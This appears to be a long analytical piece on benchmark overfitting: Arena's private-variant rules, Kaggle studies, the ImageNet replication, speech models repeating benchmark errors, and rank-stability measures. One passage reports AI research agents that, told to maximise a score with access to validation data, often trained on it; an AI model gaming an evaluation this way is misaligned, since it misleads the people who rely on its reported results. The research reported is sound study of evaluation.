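After the dispute, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. In September 2025 it adopted a broader rule, described in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, that gives any model tested anonymously and then released a "preliminary" label until it has enough fresh votes. The changelog doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

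The label does not necessarily mean that Arena discards votes from before release. It can do so, as in July 2026, when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards. The changelog does not include a reason for this, and the general policy does not require the same for other models.

Singh and colleagues also criticized how Arena retires models. They found that 205 of the 243 public models rarely appeared in battles any more, although Arena had officially retired only 47. This weakens the argument about fresh votes for older models, because a model that no longer appears cannot collect any. In response, Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, and since July 2025 it has given extra weight to battles involving models that appear less often.

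The rules on private variants have changed less. Arena's April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets developers test several variants before release, subject to the system's capacity. The version in force in late October, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps that rule. Neither sets a maximum number of variants. Arena gives the results to the developer privately, and the developer can withdraw a variant during testing. A developer cannot stop a test of a model that is already public, and Arena publishes that model's score whatever the result.

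Arena allows unreleased models in up to 80 percent of battles. For models listed shortly before their public release, Arena now also requires the developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the entry if they differ. This addresses the Llama 4 problem directly, but it does not stop developers from testing many variants and picking the best.

Arena now has a financial reason to welcome more testing. It sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). The investment research firm Sacra reports that customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use. A strict cap on variants could reduce Arena's income, though neither account shows that revenue influenced the rules.

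### Counting the variants that disappear

If a maintainer logs only published scores, a developer who made 27 attempts and published one would appear to have made a single attempt. The log would understate both how much luck contributed to the winning score and how much feedback the developer received. The maintainer therefore needs to log each variant when it enters testing and keep the entry after the variant is withdrawn. Even if a variant is withdrawn too early to get a score, its developer may have collected thousands of prompts from the test.

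LMArena reported more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models in its first two years. Readers can't tell from these totals how many variants were behind any particular score. The maintainer should show, beside each released model, how many variants its developer tested for that launch, including those on specialised leaderboards and linked accounts.

The variants' scores are worth publishing as well as their number, because the number alone doesn't show how much of the winner's lead is likely to be luck. If the 27 variants were equally good and received 3,000 votes each, their scores should have a standard deviation of about six points. If the actual figure is close to that, the winner is probably just lucky, but if it is 21 points, most of the lead is real.

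A developer can compare versions on ArenaHard with an AI judge and send only the best one to Arena, so even a complete log of tests on Arena would not include the others. Fresh votes would correct for luck in that choice, but not for tuning to the kinds of prompts and answers that do well on Arena.

### Caps, retraction bans and fresh tests

Singh and colleagues recommend capping the number of private variants and keeping a permanent record of every score. A third option is to run a fresh test of the chosen variant. The figures below assume 3,000 votes per variant and, where there is no cap, 27 equally good variants.

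| Measure | Average inflation of the published score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of three variants per launch | 5 points | Developers may use linked accounts |
| Ban on retracting scores | 13 points, but readers can see the other 26 scores | Reveals results for unreleased models |
| Fresh test, with earlier votes discarded | None | Keeps the real advantage of having more variants to choose from |

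The researchers propose a cap of three variants at the same time, but a developer could replace them every month and test 36 in a year. They also suggest a limit for each launch, which is harder to get around. It also limits how many prompts a developer can collect through private variants, which neither of the other measures does.

A ban on retracting scores conflicts with Arena's policy of publishing results only for models that the public can use. Developers may not want competitors to learn about unreleased models, and a strict ban could push their testing elsewhere. Arena could reduce this problem by publishing the unreleased variants' scores under code names after the developer releases the chosen model. Readers would learn how many variants the developer tested and how each scored, but not how the variants differed.

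The most direct way to correct for luck is to retest the winning variant on new votes, which takes few extra battles. Arena does not match two unreleased models against each other, so testing 27 variants with 3,000 votes each takes 81,000 battles, and another 3,000 for the winner would add less than 4 percent. To remove the inflation completely, Arena would have to calculate the official score only from the votes in the first retest, because a developer allowed to repeat the retest could select the luckiest score again.

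## How much overfitting studies have found

The worst-case formulas describe a developer who sets out to exploit the scores, but most developers are trying to build a good model. In the largest study of what happens in practice, Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle competitions and found little adaptive overfitting, typically less than one percentage point of accuracy even among the top entries.

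### Measuring overfitting in 120 competitions

Kaggle releases the public and private scores of past submissions, so researchers can compare them across many contests. Roelofs and colleagues used the gap between a model's public and private accuracy to estimate overfitting. Private accuracy stands in for accuracy on the whole population of similar items, which nobody can measure directly. This works if the organisers divided the test items at random and competitors could not adapt to the private part. Competitors receive the private items without answers and could still tune a model to them, but the researchers assumed this had little effect.

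The researchers selected classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions. Of these, 34 were scored by accuracy and 86 by one of four other measures. The researchers examined the accuracy contests most closely, because they could calculate the chance error in those contests from the score and the number of items alone. They looked at each contest in three increasingly sensitive ways.

The researchers first plotted the public and private accuracy of every submission. If many competitors had overfitted, public accuracy would have kept rising while private accuracy stalled. In 33 of the 34 contests, the two rose together and stayed nearly equal. The exception was TAU Robot Surface Detection, whose organisers confirmed that the public and private parts differed because of how they had split the data.

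The researchers repeated the comparison for the top 10 percent of submissions by public accuracy, which had the most opportunity to overfit. Two of the four largest contests showed almost no gap. In a third, private accuracy was about a point higher than public accuracy. Only the fourth, a contest on predicting purchases for the insurer Allstate, had higher public accuracy, also by about a point.

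The Allstate contest had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public items. On a yes-or-no test of that size, a majority vote over that many random submissions would raise the public score by about 14 points without any real improvement, so the competitors overfit far less than they could have.

For the most sensitive comparison, the researchers built a null model, a calculation of what chance alone would produce. They kept a submission's total number of mistakes fixed and considered many random divisions of the test items into public and private sets. The p-value is the share of divisions that produce a gap between the two scores at least as large as the real one, in either direction. For example, a model that scores 82 percent on 1,000 public items and 76 percent on 400 private ones makes 276 mistakes in all. Only about 1 percent of random divisions would separate its two scores by six points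 or more.

If chance explained every gap, about 5 percent of the p-values would be below 0.05, 10 percent below 0.10, and so on. Most of the largest contests had more small p-values than that. The p-values were smallest for the top 10 percent of submissions, larger for all submissions together, and largest for each team's first submission, which the team had the least opportunity to adapt to the leaderboard.

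Mild adaptive overfitting would produce that order, but other things contribute to it. Choosing the top 10 percent by public score favours submissions that were lucky on the public items, even if their developers never looked at the leaderboard. The null model also gives each submission its own random division, whereas all submissions to a contest share one. If that division suits a popular type of model, hundreds of similar submissions will show the same gap by chance.

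A large test set can also make a trivial gap statistically significant. In the Allstate contest, where accuracy was around 55 percent, the gap had a standard error of only 0.24 points. A one-point gap would be about four standard errors, far more than chance would explain, but it would matter little to most people using the model.

### Small test sets and non-random splits

Averaged over all submissions, the gap was between −2 and +2 points in all but five of the accuracy contests, and about as many contests had a negative gap as a positive one. One of the five was the robot contest with the faulty split. Three others had very small test sets. One had 90 public items, and the other two had 100 and 209 private items. The last had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but they came from only seven people, so the test set was effectively much smaller than that.

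Roelofs and colleagues do not count these five contests as examples of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap was smaller among the very best submissions. That is a good reason to doubt that competitors' use of the leaderboard caused the gaps. However, small test sets are also the easiest to overfit. Without these contests, the results fairly represent a typical large competition but are less informative about benchmarks with a few hundred items.

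The 86 contests that used other measures looked similar. Kaggle's data contains only the overall scores for these contests, not the results on individual items, so the researchers could not calculate how much of the variation was due to chance.

The findings led Roelofs and colleagues to question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. Their evidence does not justify that doubt, because Kaggle awards its prizes by private score. Competitors risk losing if they overfit to the public items, which gives them a strong reason to check improvements on other data. Developers lack that incentive when readers see only their public scores.

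### Why practice is milder than the worst case

One explanation is that developers submit similar models. The usual bound on overfitting adds up every model's chance of getting a misleading score. If two models are nearly identical, this counts the same bad luck twice. Mania and colleagues avoid much of the double counting by starting from one model and adding only the extra risk from each of the others:

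P(any score is too high by ε) ≤ P(A) + Σ P(Bᵢ and not A).

Here A means that the first model's score is too high by at least ε − t, where t is a small allowance, and Bᵢ means that model i's score is too high by at least ε. When two models get mostly the same items right and wrong, one rarely gets a very lucky score without the other getting a fairly lucky one, so the added terms are small.

With the 85 percent agreement measured on ImageNet, a maintainer can score about four times as many models as the 257,397 that the usual bound allows. For a fixed number of models, however, the guaranteed error falls by only about 4 percent, because the possible error depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

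Under the stronger assumption that every model gets the easy images right and the models' mistakes on the rest are independent, the maintainer can score many more models, about 100 million. Real ImageNet models do not fit this assumption exactly because they also tend to fail on the same hard images, but Mania and colleagues argue that this probably makes overfitting even less likely.

Automated searches produce similar models too. Mania and colleagues ran a program that designs neural networks for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. Twenty randomly chosen designs had an average accuracy of 96.8 percent, and any two of them were both right or both wrong on 97.5 percent of images on average. If their mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been about 94 percent. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer images on which their results can differ, so a benchmark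 can become harder to overfit as accuracy rises.

Similarity is only part of the explanation, though. These calculations assume that developers choose their models without using earlier scores. Mania and colleagues also prove a bound for developers who do use them, but it requires similarity among all the models a developer might have submitted in response to any possible scores. They did not test whether real developers meet that condition. When developers simply pick the model with the highest score, similarity of this degree removes little more than a third of the amount by which luck is expected to inflate that score, which would not be enough to reduce a 14-point bias to one point.

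Another explanation, which Blum and Hardt suggested, is that developers respond mainly to improvements and so learn little about individual test items. Bertran and colleagues tested this with AI research agents that, after each submission, learned only whether it had beaten the best one so far. The agents could make 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the number of ways to place the other six is

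49! / (6! × 43!) ≈ 14 million.

This is about 24 bits of information, compared with 49 bits if any sequence of yes-or-no answers were possible. For accuracy on 5,000 items, the basic bound limits the error at the seventh improvement to less than 4.7 points with 95 percent confidence. A sharper calculation reduced the limit to 0.6 to 2.5 points, depending on the task and the stage of the search. Validation and held-out accuracy actually differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

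On all eight tasks, the restricted agents did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw exact scores, so the exact scores evidently added little. The agents were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, such as different types of model, and a yes-or-no answer was enough to tell which was better.

Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 items showed that keeping only improvements offers little protection on a very small test set. It also offers less protection when a leaderboard reports several criteria. A submission with a poor overall score may still be the best under some other weighting of the criteria, so the leaderboard can reveal new information with nearly every submission. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* proves that, over a certain range, the number of items needed to keep such a leaderboard accurate grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

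### Do the Kaggle results apply to language models?

Kaggle competitors do not see the answers to the test questions, but a language model may have trained on a benchmark's published answers. Training on those answers can inflate its score even if its developer overfits to earlier scores no more than Kaggle competitors do. Some models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which suggests that public scores can be inflated by much more than Roelofs and colleagues found, although the leading models had little or no drop.

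Commercial incentives also differ, since a company can advertise a high public score whether or not a private test confirms it. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on test data as common practice in research too. It suggests that, because training has become so expensive, researchers assume a comparison is fair as long as every model was tuned on the same test set. Earlier studies had not isolated the effect of tuning every model this way.

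Automation has so far caused less overfitting than its speed might suggest. In one experiment by Bertran and colleagues, agents saw exact validation scores and made up to several hundred rounds of changes, but validation and held-out results stayed close on all eight tasks. The agents were given neutral instructions to try a range of approaches, and they could not open the validation data.

Agents that were given the validation data and told to maximise the score often trained on that data. For several of these tasks, the researchers also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels to make memorisation more rewarding. Because they made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. The result is still a realistic warning for benchmarks with published answers, where an agent told only to raise the score could train on those answers.

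Most tasks in the ordinary experiments used well-known public datasets, and the agents ran on a Claude model that may have seen some of these datasets in training. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model. They still recommend repeating the experiments with data collected after Claude was trained.

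### Newer evidence from Kaggle

*Kaggle Chronicles*, an analysis of 15 years of Kaggle data by two of the platform's users, reports a seemingly larger effect. It finds that public and private scores typically differ by 5 to 10 percent. For each contest, it calculates

average of |public − private| / (highest public score − lowest public score) × 100%.

This figure is a percentage of the range of scores, not of accuracy, and it counts gaps in both directions. Chance alone can produce a figure of this size. In a contest with 400 public and 1,600 private items, a model with 80 percent accuracy would show an average gap of about 1.8 points between its public and private scores by chance. If public scores ranged from 50 to 90 percent, that gap would be 4.5 percent of the range. The result is therefore compatible with the small effects that Roelofs and colleagues found.

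The largest discrepancies had specific causes. One contest asked competitors to predict a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans, but it had only about 310 samples, and the scores were hardly distinguishable from guessing. In the contest on forecasting Walmart's sales, many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, which fitted the public period. They expected sales to rise in June, as in previous years, but the trend broke in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 fell far down the final ranking, while some teams that had avoided the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. The teams that fell had tuned their forecasts to the public score, but they fell so far because the sales trend changed.

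Two competitors' accounts from 2026 show how small improvements can disappear. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* compares how 65 individual changes to one entry affected its public and private scores. The contest had 103 public and 206 private images, and scores measured error, so lower was better.

| Size of the change in public score | Changes tested | Same direction on the private images |
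|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or more | 29 | 23 (79%) |
| 0.003 to 0.01 | 15 | 10 (67%) |
| Below 0.003 | 21 | 12 (57%) |

For the smallest changes, the public score was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether a change would help. Larger differences in public score were not always reliable either. The corrections in the final entry improved its public score by 0.00921 but made its private score worse by 0.00025. The entrant also kept an older model because newer ones had made the public score up to 0.014 worse, but on the private images the newer models' angle measurements would have improved the score by up to 0.012.

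The final entry scored 0.239 on the public images and 0.276 on the private ones, a gap of 0.037. The late corrections explain only about 0.009 of that gap. The rest may come from earlier tuning or from harder private images. The entrant also ran another competitor's program unchanged, and it had a gap of 0.034. An early version of the entrant's own program had almost no gap.

The other account, *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, describes a contest in fine-tuning a language model to solve puzzles. The same programs generated the public and private puzzles, so the two sets should have been equally hard, but the model with the best public score did worse on the private puzzles than one with a middling public score. All the listed scores are multiples of 0.004, which suggests 250 puzzles in each set. If so, the public leader was only three puzzles ahead of the other model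 on the public set and seven behind it on the private set.

If the two models gave different results on 15 percent of the puzzles, the standard error of the difference between them would be about six puzzles on each set, so chance could easily explain the reversal. The competitor's seven listed submissions averaged 0.834 on the public puzzles and 0.837 on the private ones. These averages show no sign of general inflation, but the public score is too imprecise to identify the best model.

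Both accounts come from individual competitors who examined their own results, and people whose scores changed unexpectedly may be more likely to write about them. The accounts are therefore useful for showing how selection goes wrong, but not for estimating how often it does.

### Speech models that repeat a benchmark's mistakes

Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) at Hume AI, a voice AI company, looked for benchmark-specific behaviour in 11 openly available speech-recognition models. Their paper, *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, used mistakes in VoxPopuli, a benchmark of speeches from the European Parliament. For example, many speakers begin with "Thank you, Mr President", but the official transcripts leave out the "Thank you", so a model that transcribes every word loses points.

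To find such mistakes, the researchers looked for places where four accurate models all disagreed with the official transcript. In a subset that people had corrected by hand, 93 percent of these places contained genuine mistakes. The mistakes affected about 3 percent of the words. The six models with the best VoxPopuli scores, with word error rates of 5.4 to 5.8 percent, reproduced between 18 and 30 percent of the mistakes. Models with error rates of 6.5 percent or more reproduced at most 10 percent.

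By a rough calculation, reproducing 30 percent of the benchmark's mistakes would lower a model's error rate by about 0.9 points, and reproducing 10 percent would lower it by 0.3. The six leading models were at least 0.7 points ahead of the weaker group, so repeating these mistakes could account for much of their lead.

In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird also silenced numbers in recordings. Some of the strongest models still produced the missing number in about 30 to 40 percent of examples from LibriSpeech, a benchmark of audiobook readings. LibriSpeech's transcripts are inconsistent about spellings such as "any one" and "anyone". In another test, eight of the 11 models matched the transcripts' choice of spelling more often than they would have by switching at random.

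Because a model could sometimes guess a missing number from the rest of the sentence, the researchers also tested parliamentary speeches and audiobook readings recorded after the models' training. Several models recovered fewer numbers from these than from the benchmark recordings. When a generic synthetic voice read one of the "Thank you, Mr President" sentences, all 11 models included the "Thank you", although six had left it out for the original recording. Adding a few seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of VoxPopuli recordings made five models much less likely to repeat the mistakes. These results are strong evidence that some models recognise the sound of the benchmark and change what they write.

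These results are not evidence of adaptive overfitting, because the tests do not measure how developers used earlier scores. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), which describes Hume's own benchmark, interprets the repeated mistakes and recovered numbers as memorisation. Lebryk and colleagues are more cautious, listing leaked data, memorisation and the selection of models by benchmark score as possible causes. Selection alone cannot make a model recognise recordings, but it can favour a version that already does.

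Training on VoxPopuli's official training set, which is permitted, may also have contributed. In a widely used version of the dataset, 40 percent of the speakers in the test set also appear in the training set. But the six models reproduced 22 percent of the mistakes for those speakers and 26 percent for the others, so shared speakers alone do not explain why the models reproduced them.

Hume has a commercial interest in the findings, since it promotes its own benchmark with unpublished recordings as part of the solution. However, none of the 11 models was its own, and it published the code and the models' transcripts, which lets others check the work. Hugging Face has added two of the tests to its Open ASR Leaderboard.

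### When is the effect large?

The number of test items explains much of the difference between the studies of score-based selection.

| Setting | Items used for selection | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Top entries in the Allstate contest | 59,657 | About 1 point |
| AI agents told only whether they had improved | 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.0 to 1.9 points |
| Top entry on SWE-bench Verified | 500 | About 0.9 points |
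| A program rewriting a model's instructions | 256 | 1 to 5 points |
| The same program with fewer items | 16 | 13 to 20 points |

The estimates are not strictly comparable, because the tasks and methods differ, and the SWE-bench Verified figure leaves out any private selection.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, though they say a firm recommendation would need broader research. MMLU has more than 10,000 items, but GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions and CritPt has 70. On the hypothetical leaderboard, choosing the highest scorer among twelve equally good models would inflate the winning score by an expected 2.1 points with 1,000 public items and about 0.7 points with 10,000.

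Overfitting also depends on the size of a developer's improvements. On 10,000 items, a developer can reliably recognise a three-point gain, but a series of 0.2-point gains would be mostly noise. Overfitting is also likely to be worse when developers benefit more from the public score than from a private one, and when they can see detailed results for each task. If the answers are public, a larger test set offers much less protection, because a developer can train on 10,000 answers almost as easily as on 1,000.

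## What stable monthly rankings show about benchmark integrity

A maintainer who has no private set, or can use one only rarely, still has the monthly rankings. But a year of nearly unchanged rankings does not show that nobody has overfitted, because overfitting often leaves the order of models unchanged, and rankings often shift even on a sound benchmark.

### Measuring rank stability

Rank stability is the degree to which the order of models stays the same between two dates, and the usual measure is a rank correlation. Spearman's version depends on how many places each model has moved. For m models without ties, where d is one model's change in rank,

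ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)).

Kendall's version looks at every pair of models and asks whether the same one is ahead on both dates:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Both equal 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is exactly reversed. Suppose model A falls from first place to third:

| Model | Rank in January | Rank in February | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
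| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 6, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. Five models form ten pairs. Eight keep their order and two (A with B, and A with C) reverse it, so Kendall's correlation is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6.

Neither formula uses the scores, so a one-point lead counts the same as a ten-point lead. Swapping first and second place also lowers the correlation as much as swapping fourth and fifth, although most readers care much more about a change at the top.

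### How scores can inflate without changing the order

The table below shows five models' true accuracies and three sets of inflated public scores. Each set gives the same ranking as the true accuracies, so both correlations equal 1.

| Model | True accuracy | Everyone gains 5 points | Only the leader gains | Gains differ, but less than the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 89 | 90 | 84 |
| B | 80 | 85 | 80 | 83 |
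| C | 76 | 81 | 76 | 77 |
| D | 72 | 77 | 72 | 75 |
| E | 68 | 73 | 68 | 70 |

When every score rises by five points, comparisons among these five models are still fair. But the rise looks like progress since last year, and a new model with an uninflated score of 82 percent would enter in third place instead of second. When only the leader's score is inflated, its lead over B grows from four points to ten, and a buyer might pay much more for a model that is only slightly better. In the last column, B seems to have almost caught up with A, though without inflation it is still four points behind.

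Ranks can also stay stable because few models have been retested. Leaderboards keep old entries, and an unchanged model that gives the same answers to the same questions will get the same score every month. If 36 of 40 entries are like this, their order relative to each other cannot change. The other four may be new models, which a rank correlation excludes because it needs a rank on both dates. It therefore leaves out the models whose developers have seen the most earlier scores.

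Even when the calculation includes an overfitted model, the correlation can stay high because the other models' ranks change little. If one of 40 models climbs from tenth place to first and pushes nine others down by one place each, Spearman's correlation is still 0.99. A climb from twentieth to first lowers it only to 0.96.

### Why ranks move on a sound benchmark

Kaggle users call the rank changes between a contest's public and private leaderboards its "shake-up". Roelofs and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks, because chance alone can reorder entries with nearly equal scores. When they informally compared their results with another researcher's analysis of shake-ups, the two mostly agreed on which contests had problems, such as a non-random split. A shake-up is therefore a reason to examine a contest more closely, but it is a poor measure of overfitting.

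Suppose two models on the hypothetical leaderboard differ in true accuracy by one point and give different results on 15 percent of items. On 400 fresh private items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.9 points, so the weaker model will score higher about 30 percent of the time.

With many models, the correlation depends heavily on how far apart their accuracies are. The following figures are for honest models tested on two separate sets of 400 items, assuming their true accuracies are normally distributed.

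| Standard deviation of true accuracy | Expected Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.33 |
| 2 points | 0.66 |
| 5 points | 0.92 |
| 10 points | 0.98 |

Monthly rankings will look very stable on a leaderboard that lists both tiny models and the best commercial ones, and unstable on one that lists only close competitors, even if no model on either has overfitted. A maintainer can raise the correlation between monthly rankings by keeping some very weak models on the list.

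Real progress also changes ranks, since a developer that releases a much better model should overtake others. In a fast-moving field, a leaderboard on which this never happened would be suspicious. A new version can also score lower than its predecessor for reasons unrelated to overfitting. On one Chinese-language benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86.4, down from 90.4 for the older DeepSeek-V3. The maintainers attributed the drop partly to long-winded answers, which their marking scheme penalised.

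### The ImageNet replication

The best-known evidence that rankings can be trusted comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that had been used intensively for almost ten years, and followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website and roughly the same years, had crowdworkers check them under the original instructions, and selected 10,000. For CIFAR-10, they selected 2,000.

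Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line describes the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

A model that scores 80 percent on the original images is expected to score 68.6 percent on the new ones, and a model that scores 70 percent is expected to score 57.5. The better model loses 11.4 points and the weaker one 12.5. If later models had scored higher because they were tuned more to the test images, they should have lost more than earlier models, and the slope of new scores against original scores would have been below 1, but on CIFAR-10 it was 1.69.

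The few changes in rank were mostly between models whose scores were close enough for chance to reorder them. The top ImageNet model, with 82.9 percent, fell to third place on the new images, and the fourth-place model, with 82.5 percent, rose to first. Both scored 72.2 percent on the new images. AlexNet ranked 64th on both sets.

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts: adaptive overfitting to the old images, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and chance. Chance accounts for about one point at most. They think difficulty accounts for most of the rest, and tested this by selecting two more sets of 10,000 photographs from the same pool of candidates. In the set used for the main result, an average of 73 percent of crowdworkers had agreed that an image showed the object in its label. In the other two sets, the averages were 85 and 93 percent.

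| Average agreement among crowdworkers | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

All the images came from one source and had correct labels, but a detail of how they were selected changed the average score by 14 points, about the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. On all three sets, the new scores still had a close linear relationship with the old ones.

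A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each AI model j has a single level of skill sⱼ, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose too that the chance of a right answer on an image is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The model's accuracy is then

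Φ( (sⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ),

Making the images harder raises μ, which lowers every score but cannot change the order. With σ = 1, raising μ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the score of a model with a skill of 1.5 from 85.6 to 76.0 percent, and that of a model with a skill of 1.0 from 76.0 to 63.8 percent. The weaker model loses more, 12.2 points compared with 9.5, as in the real data. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. The illustration also cannot represent a model that has learned particular test images, because such a model would have more skill on the old set than on the new one.

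The replication supports relative comparisons well. A reader in 2018 who chose a model well ahead on ImageNet would usually have chosen a better model for similar photographs. The replication does not support reading 83 percent as how often the model recognises objects. It also does not rule out every kind of overfitting, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. If tuning to the test images had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the order and the slope would look the same. They would have needed a second test set, drawn at random from the original pool and kept hidden, to detect this, and they knew of no such set for either benchmark.

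### Do language-model rankings replicate too?

Results like these also support Hardt's argument that rankings carry over from one dataset to another. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, his essay introducing a book of the same name (2025), he points out that popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet.

The most demanding test is ImageNot, a dataset that Hardt's group made as different from ImageNet as possible while keeping the same size and number of classes. People carefully checked ImageNet's images, whereas ImageNot's came from an unchecked web crawl and were chosen only because the words around them resembled the class name. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, popular image classifier designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets, and each design improved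 on earlier ones by a similar amount. Tuning to ImageNet's test images could hardly have helped on ImageNot, so this is strong evidence that the ImageNet order reflected real differences between designs.

But the researchers trained every design from scratch on ImageNot, so all of them had the same preparation, whereas each company trains its language models on its own data. A model with more training for a particular test can therefore outrank a better one. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory orders, even when meant to measure similar skills. The rankings agreed better once every model had received the same training for each benchmark. Without that correction, two benchmarks of the same skill could each produce a steady ranking month after month while placing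 different models first.

Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem, which Hardt's essay traces to the theory of voting. Adding weak models can change the order of the strongest ones. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, while model B comes second on the first two and first on the third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two new models enter, which come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task, so its average rank becomes 2 and B takes the lead, although neither model has changed. Leaderboards that average scores instead of ranks avoid this problem.

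For these reasons, Hardt does not extend the argument from the ImageNet era to combined rankings of language models. Quanta Magazine reported in October 2026 that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

### What LLMEval-Fair held fixed

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) claim in *LLMEval-Fair* that rankings on their benchmark of Chinese university exam questions are exceptionally stable. Each model answers a random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of more than 220,000. A language model marks the answers, and each model's score is reported as a percentage of the score of the best model, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro. The team tested nearly 60 models over 30 months.

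The stability claim refers to rankings across different samples of questions, not across those 30 months. The researchers scored the same five models on three samples of 1,000 questions, one of 2,000 and one of 4,000, and the order was the same every time.

| Model | Lowest relative score | Highest relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.5 | 98.1 |
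| Qwen-3-32B | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 91.5 |
| o3-mini | 84.1 | 86.7 |

Only the sample changed, while the models, question bank and marking method stayed the same. The test therefore shows that 1,000 questions are enough to separate these five models. They were easy to separate, however, because neighbouring models were at least 1.9 points apart in every sample. The full leaderboard has much closer pairs, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 90.36 and Qwen-3-235B at 90.32, which could easily swap places in a new sample.

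This test would not have detected overfitting, because a model that had trained on the bank would have had an advantage in every sample drawn from it. Dividing by the leader's score also hides some kinds of inflation. If contamination had raised every model's score by 5 percent, the relative scores would not have changed. The paper cites Doubao's perfect stability as a reason for choosing it as the reference, but Doubao's relative score is always 100 percent because its score is divided by itself.

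Another experiment in the paper shows that a perfect rank correlation can reveal little. The researchers had expanded the bank by rewriting questions, for example turning the options of a multiple-choice question into separate questions. To check that this had not distorted the results, they tested five models on original and rewritten questions about the same facts.

| Model | Original questions | Rewritten questions | Change |
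|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 92.6 | 91.9 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.5 | 91.0 | −1.4 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 89.7 | 86.1 | −3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 81.4 | −3.2 |
| o3-mini | 74.9 | 80.8 | +5.9 |

The ranking is identical, so Spearman's correlation is 1, even though GPT-4o's lead over o3-mini shrank from 9.8 points to 0.7. The paper attributes o3-mini's gain to the new format, but training on the rewritten questions could also have narrowed the gap without changing the ranking.

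The paper also treats disagreement between rankings as evidence of contamination. For six models, the LLMEval-Fair ranking correlated at about 0.66 to 0.71 with those from two public benchmarks, AGIEval and C-Eval. With so few models, none of these correlations differs significantly from zero, so they are weak evidence of how well the rankings agree. To look for memorisation, the researchers asked models to fill in missing parts of 1,000 questions. They report that the two models C-Eval ranked too high, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Doubao-1.5-Pro, were the best at filling in the gaps. Their counts contradict this, because DeepSeek-V3 completed 136 C-Eval questions and Doubao-1.5-Pro only 117. Yet C-Eval ranked DeepSeek-V3 two places lower than LLMEval-Fair did.

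The private bank was not completely secret either. Claude-Sonnet-4 completed 179 of its questions, the same number as from the English part of AGIEval. The questions came from real university exams, so some may already have been on the web. The team has since published the entire bank, so a stable ranking on it after publication is no evidence that developers have not trained on the questions.

### LiveBench's monthly updates

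*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing stability over time. The benchmark has 1,000 questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and data analysis, many based on recent competitions, papers and news. The maintainers plan to replace about a sixth of the questions every month and to keep each new batch private for a month. After two updates, they reported a rank correlation above 0.997 between each version and the next, and concluded that the rankings had stayed consistent.

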